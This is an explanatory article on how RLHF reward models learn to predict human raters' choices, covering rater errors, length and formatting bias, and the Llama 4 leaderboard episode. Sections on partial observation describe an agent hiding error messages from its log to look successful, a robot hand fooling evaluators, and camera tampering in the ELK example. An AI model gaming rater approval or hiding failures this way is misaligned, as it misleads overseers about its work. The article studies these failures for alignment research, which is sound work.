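# Reward models as learned simulators of human raters' approval

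## How human comparisons become a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single number, or score, to an answer to a prompt. To train it, developers show a human rater two AI answers to the same prompt, record which one the rater picks, and adjust the network until the picked answers tend to score higher. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers train the policy on scores instead of direct human ratings because it writes hundreds of thousands of answers during training, far more than anyone could pay people to judge.

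The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application to text, in which raters picked the best of four answers. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used it to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

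Developers can now also get rewards from written rubrics, programs that check answers, and language models acting as judges, the approach in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026). But people still do this work. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" to test and improve its systems. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the wider workforce includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

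### From a choice to a score

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave raters at Anthropic instructions that included the following example. A cat owner has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. One answer advises doing it slowly, giving each animal a safe space and calling a professional if serious problems arise. The other recommends a website that it says has great advice on the subject, but the AI has very likely made the website up.

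In practice, both answers are sampled from a language model. The model writes one word-piece at a time, drawing each at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. The rater reads both answers and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and a label marking the rater's choice make up a preference pair. For InstructGPT, OpenAI sped up collection by having raters rank four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

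The reward model starts life as a language model too. Engineers remove the last layer, which would predict the next word-piece, and put in a layer that outputs one number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices, developers most often use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

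The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the rater picks the first answer. If the first answer scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. The first score minus the second is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks the first answer over the second.

Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

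$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. Suppose the slow-introduction answer currently leads the website answer by one point. If the rater picks it, the loss on this pair is 0.31 and the scores barely move. If the rater picks the website, the loss is 1.31, and the correction, which narrows the gap, is almost three times as strong. Nothing in the formula depends on why the rater chose, or on whether the website exists.

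A single choice has little effect on the scores, but thousands of similar pairs move them towards a balance between raters' conflicting choices. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes minimising this loss as matching the predicted probabilities to the human win rates in the data. If 70% of raters pick the slow introduction over the website, the best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points.

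The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 points to every answer about the dog and the cat would leave every predicted choice unchanged, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a 3 on one prompt and a 1 on another don't show that the first answer is better, since no rater compared them. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by its raters averaged zero. The size of the gap between two scores for the same prompt is meaningful, because doubling every gap would change the predicted probabilities.

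### From a score to a trained model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a language model, scores them all, and keeps the top one. This needs no further training, and only the order of the scores matters.

RLHF proper changes the language model itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in all the OpenAI and Anthropic work above) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that the policy $\pi$ maximises

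$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

averaged over prompts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have written. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the charge: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

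This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's score divided by $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Mathematicians call this exponential tilting, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) treats it as the common aim of the whole family of RLHF methods. This policy is optimal because, for any one prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. Again, only differences between scores matter, because a constant added to every score on a prompt cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$.

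Suppose the starting model recommends the slow introduction and the website equally often, and 70% of raters prefer the slow introduction. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy would favour the slow introduction by 7 to 3, the same odds as the raters. But developers set $\beta$ much lower. At 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their main models, the ideal odds are $(7/3)^{20}$, or about 23 million to one. If 60% of raters had instead chosen the website, the ideal policy at that value would recommend it about 3,300 times for every slow introduction. Real training runs are finite and stop short of this ideal, but they still turn a modest majority among raters into something close to a rule in the policy. Ouyang and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.02 for InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues used 0.001, which made the penalty so small that they thought it might be unnecessary.

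Best-of-n moves the model much less far from its starting point than reinforcement learning does. Its divergence from the starting model is at most about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for eight samples and 5.2 for 512. The final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues, trained with reinforcement learning, had divergences of 14 and 18. Reaching 14 with best-of-n would require about three million samples per prompt.

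### What raters see

The reward score reflects whatever is in the raters' choices, so the conditions they work under matter. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chosen partly for how well their judgments matched the researchers'. A rater saw the prompt and one answer at a time, rated each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as violent content or harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, but they had not written most of the prompts and could not see what a customer wanted an answer for. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison.

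OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's raters asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the order of priority changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". So even a rater who followed the training instructions perfectly would have taught the reward model a somewhat different standard from the one the researchers had in mind. InstructGPT also sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had asked raters to reward epistemic humility and the reward model had learned to do the same.

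Anthropic's raters worked inside a live chat. They wrote a message, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, though the detailed instructions asked them to check specific claims and be very suspicious of web links. Raters did little checking, as the researchers had expected, and often chose replies with broken links, which are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. Pay may have contributed, since around 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned a fee per task and so had a reason to hurry.

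Checking is far easier in some tasks than in others. Raters comparing two summaries of a Reddit post can check them against the post on the screen, and Stiennon and colleagues paid their raters by the hour. When comparing replies to an open question, raters have only their general knowledge and whatever time they are willing to spend searching.

There is little sign that these pressures have ended. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the working conditions of data workers in the United States. AI may also do some of the judging, since the headline of Schwartz's article says that OpenAI's trainers "cheated with AI".

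### How well the score predicts raters

The usual test of a reward model is to take pairs of answers it has not trained on and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters for InstructGPT's reward model into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. Accuracy was 72.4% on raters in the training groups and 69.6% on raters in the group left out, so most of what the model had learned also applied to raters it had not trained on. A later section covers how far groups of people differ.

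The reward model's accuracy of 72% was close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, 72.6%. A separate set of raters, who had produced no training data, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar match on news summaries, where their larger reward model agreed with raters on 66.5% of pairs and raters agreed with each other on 66.9%.

Disagreement among raters limits a reward model's measured accuracy because the test compares each prediction with one person's choice. If 70% of raters would choose the slow introduction, a perfect predictor will choose it too, but will be marked wrong whenever the test label came from one of the other 30%. This limit is usually higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. If a share $m$ of raters sides with the majority on a pair, the best possible accuracy is $m$, while two raters drawn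 at random agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If the majority share were the same on every pair, $m$ would be about 0.84, so the limit would be about 84%. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 72.6%. The true limit is presumably somewhere in between. The InstructGPT reward model may therefore have predicted its raters almost as well as possible, or fallen more than ten points short, and we can't tell which from the published averages.

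A reward model's accuracy also depends on how difficult the pairs are to judge. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on answers from successively better language models, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 70% to 67%. They attributed the drop to good answers being harder to tell apart.

Some researchers correct for the noise. *TripScore* (2025), on travel planning, assumes that every item has a hidden correct label and that annotators get it wrong independently and at random. Human agreement of 71.7% then implies that a typical annotator is right 83.9% of the time, and a model that matches annotators on 60.3% of items is estimated to match the correct label on 68.9%. The assumption is reasonable for slips of attention. Collecting more labels also helps with such slips. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to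 77%.

Neither majority voting nor noise correction fixes a mistake that most raters share. If most raters like the look of a web link and don't click on it, the majority vote will favour the link, and the noise correction will treat that preference as correct. A reward model that has learned to score links highly will then look more accurate.

Researchers who use the same formula describe its target differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) presents the fitted score as an approximation to the "ground-truth reward function". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as an approximation to human preferences, not to the true reward, which nobody observes. The two descriptions are equivalent when raters choose the better answer. They differ when a rater prefers an answer that refers to a nonexistent website, because a high score can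 then correctly predict the rater's choice but misjudge the answer's quality.

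## What the training objective makes the score estimate

The Bradley-Terry model treats the difference between two answers' scores as the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first over the second. With unlimited comparisons, training would bring this difference to the raters' actual log-odds. The quality of the answers affects those odds only by affecting which answer raters pick.

### The best possible fit

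Take one prompt and two answers, and let $p$ be the share of raters who pick the first. Write $d$ for the first answer's score minus the second's. The average training loss on this pair is

$$\ell(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - p$. The loss falls as long as the predicted share $\sigma(d)$ is below the true share and rises once it is above, so it has a single minimum at $\sigma(d) = p$, where $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The same loss also splits into two parts:

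$$\ell(d) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \sigma(d)\big)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ in the loss comes from disagreement among raters, and no choice of scores can reduce it. Training reduces only the rest of the loss, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the raters' actual choices and the predicted ones. If 60% of raters pick the worse of two answers, the scores with the lowest loss rank it higher.

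The score differences can match the raters' log-odds on every pair only if those log-odds add up. If answer A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. The network must also be flexible enough to give every answer the required score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that under these conditions the choice probabilities determine all the scores up to an additive constant, a result it credits to Skalse and colleagues (2023). This holds because the logistic function is invertible, so each probability corresponds to exactly one score difference.

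Real raters' preferences do not fit a set of scores exactly. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. No set of scores reproduces all three figures. If each comparison is equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores predict about 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. This misfit makes the score a worse predictor of raters' preferences, but there is no reason to expect it to make the score a better measure of answer quality.

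Log-odds also combine how much better an answer is with how easily raters can tell. A spelling mistake that every rater notices may lower an answer's score more than a made-up website that nobody checks.

### A correct answer with a lower score

Suppose that raters respond to quality and also like long answers, so that their log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

$$2\,\Delta q + 0.5\,\Delta \ell$$

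Here $\Delta q$ is the first answer's lead in quality, by some standard that doesn't depend on the raters, and $\Delta \ell$ is its lead in length, in hundreds of words. Suppose a correct answer is 1 point better in quality than an incorrect one but 500 words shorter. Its log-odds are $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, so raters choose it about 38% of the time, and a perfectly trained reward model gives it a score 0.5 lower than the incorrect answer's. In this example, 400 extra words make up for one point of quality.

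More data doesn't help, because the correct answer could only come out ahead by chance, and a larger sample makes that less likely. If ten raters judge the pair, there is about a 13% chance that most of them pick the correct answer. With a hundred raters, the chance is below 1%. With ten thousand, the estimated gap will almost always lie within about 0.04 of −0.5.

On pairs like this one, a reward model does better on the usual accuracy test if it scores the longer, incorrect answer higher. It then agrees with 62% of new labels, compared with only 38% if it scores the correct answer higher. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ideal policy for the more accurate model's scores would favour the incorrect answer by about 22,000 to one.

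### Values and mistakes can produce the same choices

Subtracting the length term would correct the score only if raters' liking for length is a bias. The example assumed that it is, but a dataset of choices cannot show this. Suppose instead that readers benefit from detail, and that each hundred words is worth a quarter of a point. The true value of an answer is then $v = q + 0.25\,\ell$, and raters who choose with log-odds $2\,\Delta v$ make no systematic mistakes. Those log-odds equal $2\,\Delta q + 0.5\,\Delta \ell$, the same formula as before. Under this assumption, the short answer is worse by a quarter of a point, and the majority is right to reject it. Both accounts give every possible choice the same probability, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

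Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

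Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and found that it favours the wrong candidates. Very short explanations include that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, that they want exactly whatever they do and pursue it perfectly, and that they want the reverse of everything they do and are perfectly bad at getting it. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and the program about as long, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

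Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer than these. It would have to specify the size of every bias in every setting. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

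Calling a reward score "human preferences" comes close to assuming that people want whatever they do. It treats random variation in choices as error and every regular pattern as something raters value. Telling raters' values apart from their consistent mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, premises about values or rationality that observation alone can't supply. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. In the length example, it would be enough to assume that extra words never make an answer better in themselves, but the developer has to supply that assumption because it can't be learned from the choices.

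Christiano had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He supposed that we had a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. He considered it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, even with these resources. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only allow an AI to imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Training for predictive accuracy can't provide that account, because a model that leaves the mistakes out predicts worse. Christiano accepted that simple assumptions about error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

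### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters with sound values can still teach an AI the wrong behavior if they are mistaken about what it did. In an early example from 2017, OpenAI researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and evaluators watching the video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball.

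Lang and colleagues worked out the consequences mathematically. In their model, the rater sees an observation $o$, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what really happened, $s$, and judges by the average value of the possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

where $G$ is the true value. The log-odds of a choice are then proportional to the difference in $G_{\text{obs}}$. Standard RLHF takes them for differences in $G$, so with unlimited data it learns how good things look to the rater.

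One of their examples is an AI agent that installs graphics software. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −3, and a failure with a hidden error at −4. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or hid an error. A trusting rater who puts the chance of a hidden error at 10% values the empty log at −0.4. The hidden failure then looks 2.6 points better than the visible one, although it is 1 point worse. If differences in points are the log-odds of the rater's choice, raters pick the hidden failure 93% of the time. They favor the visible failure only if they put the chance of a hidden error above 75%. Giving the reward model the full record, including the error, doesn't help, because training still pushes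 its scores towards what the rater thought.

Lang and colleagues proved that when RLHF in this setting settles on a suboptimal policy, and the truly optimal policies don't look best to the rater, the resulting policy must have at least one of two faults. The first, deceptive inflation, is leading raters to overestimate its work more than an optimal policy would. The second, overjustification, is giving up real value so that raters underestimate its work less. In their example of overjustification, a distrustful rater assumes that a silent installation never took place, so the agent prints a long log that the rater would rather not read.

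Raters can read every word of an answer, such as a mathematical proof, and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people checking AI summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The problem may grow as the work gets harder to judge, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that human feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass the people supervising them.

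### Modelling the raters' errors

If developers knew how raters go wrong, they could correct for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, suggests avoiding situations where raters are badly biased, or "inverting" a model of human behaviour to recover what people want. It describes learning the biases from data as a more ambitious idea.

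Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, had already tried this on simulated people who looked for rewards in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping. A neural network had to learn both how the walkers planned and what they wanted. To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that each walker planned the same way in every world. They also either provided some worlds where the rewards were already known or assumed that the walkers were close to optimal. They built in the assumption of near-optimality by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner.

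The researchers scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred wants. On average across the walkers, the method that assumed perfect rationality earned 67% of the maximum, and the one that assumed only that better actions were more likely earned 80%. Learning the biases earned 86% with the near-optimal start, 90% with some known rewards, and 2.6% with neither.

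Yet the network that recovered almost nothing predicted behaviour best. On new maps, it predicted 72% of an optimal walker's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Its 2.6% was also the same for every kind of walker. One explanation is that the network had learned the moves without using the inferred reward, much like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. This was a toy problem with simulated people, but it shows that a model can predict what a person does without knowing what they want.

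The flexible approach did worse when the walker really was optimal. The networks that learned the biases earned 86% to 89%, against 98% for an exact planning model that assumed optimality. The researchers concluded that, for the time being, AI systems would need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what raters believe. If a rater approved of the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, and the AI should get credit only for really grasping. In this framework, an outcome has features, and a person gives each feature a fixed weight according to how much they like or dislike it. The rater applies these weights to the features they believe are present. A better-informed system that knows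 the weights can apply them to the features that really are present.

Made-up links show how this could work and when it would fail. Suppose raters occasionally notice that a link is dead, and this lowers the answer's log-odds by 1.5. A correct model of raters' beliefs makes it possible to identify these cases, estimate the penalty from them, and apply it to the dead links that raters missed. If raters never notice dead links, their choices contain no information about how much they mind them. Lang and Forré's theorem requires, in general, that raters' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. In particular, raters must sometimes recognise each kind of fault.

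The graphics-software example fails this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices determine only an average of the two values. Lang and colleagues showed that a reward function could then assign any reward to suppressing errors and still fit every choice, even with a perfectly accurate model of the rater's beliefs. They also ran four small simulations in which standard RLHF chose the wrong action. Accounting for the rater's beliefs corrected it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also showed that when the choices do determine the values, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

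Nobody has an exact model of what raters believe, so Lang and Forré suggest using two versions of a language model. The first is as capable as possible and represents what an answer is really like. The second represents how the answer appears to a rater, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or because it is an earlier, weaker version from the same training run. Developers would fit the weights to raters' choices using the second version, then apply them to the first. Lang and Forré say the most speculative part of the plan is getting the second version to share raters' blind spots, and they left testing this to future work.

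All these methods separate value from error using something other than choices: known rewards, an assumption of near-rationality, or a model of beliefs. If that input is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. In the example, removing the length term fixes a bias if the preference for length is an error, but discards something readers wanted if it isn't. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also expect that new biases may matter as AI improves and rating gets harder.

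### Human simulators and direct translators

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the two things a network might learn from human labels. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple scenes in which they can tell what happened.

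A "direct translator" translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with its prediction of what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

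If every training label is correct, the two reporters give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. If people make mistakes in labelling, the human simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu mostly set such mistakes aside and concentrated on perfect labels, which was already a difficult case. Reward models face the less favourable case because their raters often make mistakes.

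In the length example, a reward model that acts as a direct translator would score answers at $2\,\Delta q$ and ignore length, while a simulator would add the length term. On the pair with the short correct answer, the translator predicts that raters will pick the correct answer 88% of the time, but they pick it only 38% of the time. The translator's average loss on this pair is 1.37, compared with 0.66 for the simulator. The two have the same loss on pairs of equal length, so all the pressure towards simulation comes from pairs where the raters' bias affects their choices.

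It is harder to say how far a real reward model goes in this direction. A network can learn a rater mistake only if the mistake is regular enough to predict and common enough to affect the loss. If raters miss false claims haphazardly, a model that ignores their mistakes has only a slightly higher loss. The base model was also trained on a great deal of text, which may make correctness easier for it to detect than an obscure quirk of the raters. Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear which reporter training would produce, even with perfect labels. The loss determines what a model would learn from unlimited data, but a real reward model trains on a limited sample and often has to score answers unlike any in it.

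### Matching choices and representing beliefs

A network can simulate a rater by only matching the rater's choices, or by also representing internally what the rater believes. A reward model that adds half a point for every hundred words matches the choices in the example, and it can do so by counting words. Another model might represent whether a rater will think an answer is careful. The two could give identical scores on the training data. But the counting model would give a high score to an answer that is long because it repeats one sentence twenty times, whereas the other might not, since no rater would think that answer was careful.

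The argument about unlimited data establishes only that the score matches raters' choices. The human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* also reasons as the person would. Lang and Forré note that language models can imitate particular people in what they write, but it is unclear whether the models' internal representations also resemble those people's. They cite evidence on both sides. In some studies, researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false, which suggests that a model can reproduce a mistake while internally representing the truth. In another study, a model trained to predict how people behave in experiments developed internal representations that helped predict people's brain activity in the same task.

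*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the example of a powerful AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city to explain why it matters whether an AI models people. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the system knows nothing about human judgment, this is reassuring, because the easiest way for its designs to look good is to be good. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may have found designs that win approval in some other way, so the developers' approval is no longer an independent check and is much weaker evidence that the designs are good.

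RLHF gives up this independence from the start, because a reward model has to predict people's choices. Even the word-counting model undermines the check. If developers select answers for a high score and then ask similar raters whether the answers improved, the same preference for length affects both the selection and the verdict. A network that represents raters' beliefs may be more worrying, because it could also favour ways of impressing people that never appeared in the training data. But a system that people supervise and correct will tend to learn about those people, so avoiding human models altogether would mean giving up much of the supervision.

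### Testing a score where raters are wrong

Researchers can test whether a reward model has learned to predict raters' choices or to recognize the better answer by looking at cases where the raters choose the worse one. More comparisons from the same raters can't settle the question, so researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on those raters' choices, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution, a planted error, or a citation that someone has looked up. They can then check which answer the reward model scores higher.

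If the score matches the raters' preference, the reward model is modeling the raters on those pairs. If it matches the standard, the reward model is modeling the task, provided that most raters were wrong and not just the one whose label is in the dataset. A score can also be wrong where raters are right, which neither description predicts. The size of the gap between the two answers' scores also helps distinguish the descriptions. In the length example, a pure model of raters would score the correct answer 0.5 below the incorrect one, and a pure model of the task would score it 2 above. If the correct answer scored 0.5 above, the reward model would be ranking the answers correctly but still reflecting much of the raters' preference for length.

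The test works best for questions whose answers someone can check. For a poem, or advice about a quarrel with a brother, there may be no standard apart from people's judgment, so it is hard to say in what sense most raters could be wrong.

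## Length and formatting

A program can count an answer's words, headings and bullet points without judging its quality. Researchers can therefore test separately whether raters' choices and reward scores favor length or formatting, and compare the results. Raters choose the longer answer somewhat more often. Many reward models have learned this preference, and some have learned little else. Several recent ones tend to score shorter answers higher on at least one task.

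### What raters choose

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the preferred answer was also the longer one in three public datasets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% in a set of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred. It was highest, at 63.1%, in RLCD, which had no human labels. A language model wrote both answers in each RLCD pair, one from a prompt that encouraged a helpful answer and the other from a prompt that encouraged an unhelpful one. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 common preference datasets, though language models had labelled some of them.

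On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 50,000 of these comparisons in *From Lists to Emojis* and found that winning answers were 20% longer on average, at 192 words compared with 160 for losing answers. Winning answers also contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often. Voters showed no comparable preference for emojis or links.

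GPT-4, which many researchers use as a judge in place of people, favoured all of these features, including emojis and links. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the answers it chose were 36% longer than the ones it rejected. In UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 rated truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, the difference was only 13%, smaller than among the human voters. The datasets contain different answers, so the percentages are not precisely comparable, but they suggest that a judge's instructions affect how much it favours length.

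None of this shows that voters chose answers because of their length, since a better model may simply write more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, tries to separate the two by adding presentation to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a language model's strength. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of that difference in the votes. For length, $z$ starts out as $(\ell_A-\ell_B)/(\ell_A+\ell_B)$, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

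The fitted weight for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time between two equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be long, and most of the voters' apparent preference for lists disappears when the model accounts for length.

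These modest weights moved some models a long way in the rankings because many models were nearly tied. With style control, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus, whose rank had puzzled its users, rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. Very positive answers had a small advantage (0.029) and neutral ones a small disadvantage, while the weight for emojis was almost exactly zero. Considering tone alone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Style weights stayed fairly stable over time in a dataset of 140,000 conversations from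 later that spring and summer, described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

### The Llama 4 episode

That same April, Meta released Llama 4 and promoted it with a high LMArena score. The score belonged to an "experimental" version of one model, Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version was in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users noticed that the downloadable version didn't write in the same expressive, emoji-filled style.

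LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. It also wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Decoder later reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

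The two versions may have differed in more than presentation. Meta had privately tested at least 27 versions before the release, and picking the best of many entries raises a score even if the entries are almost identical. But the experimental model fell in rank when LMArena controlled for length, formatting, emojis and tone, so at least part of its lead came from its style. The emojis attracted a lot of comment, but judging by the weights, they probably mattered less than the length.

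LMArena has since made its style-controlled ranking the default view, according to the *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a site that tracks leaderboards. The adjustment changes the ranking but not the votes, which still reflect raters' preferences about length and formatting. A reward model trained on those votes will learn the preferences too.

### What reward models learned about length

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same questions concisely, in its ordinary way and in detail, then scored the answers with ten public reward models. Each model gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Human judges put them in the same order. The 25 judges, who worked on language models in the tech industry, chose concise answers over ordinary ones 11% of the time and detailed answers over ordinary ones 62% of the time.

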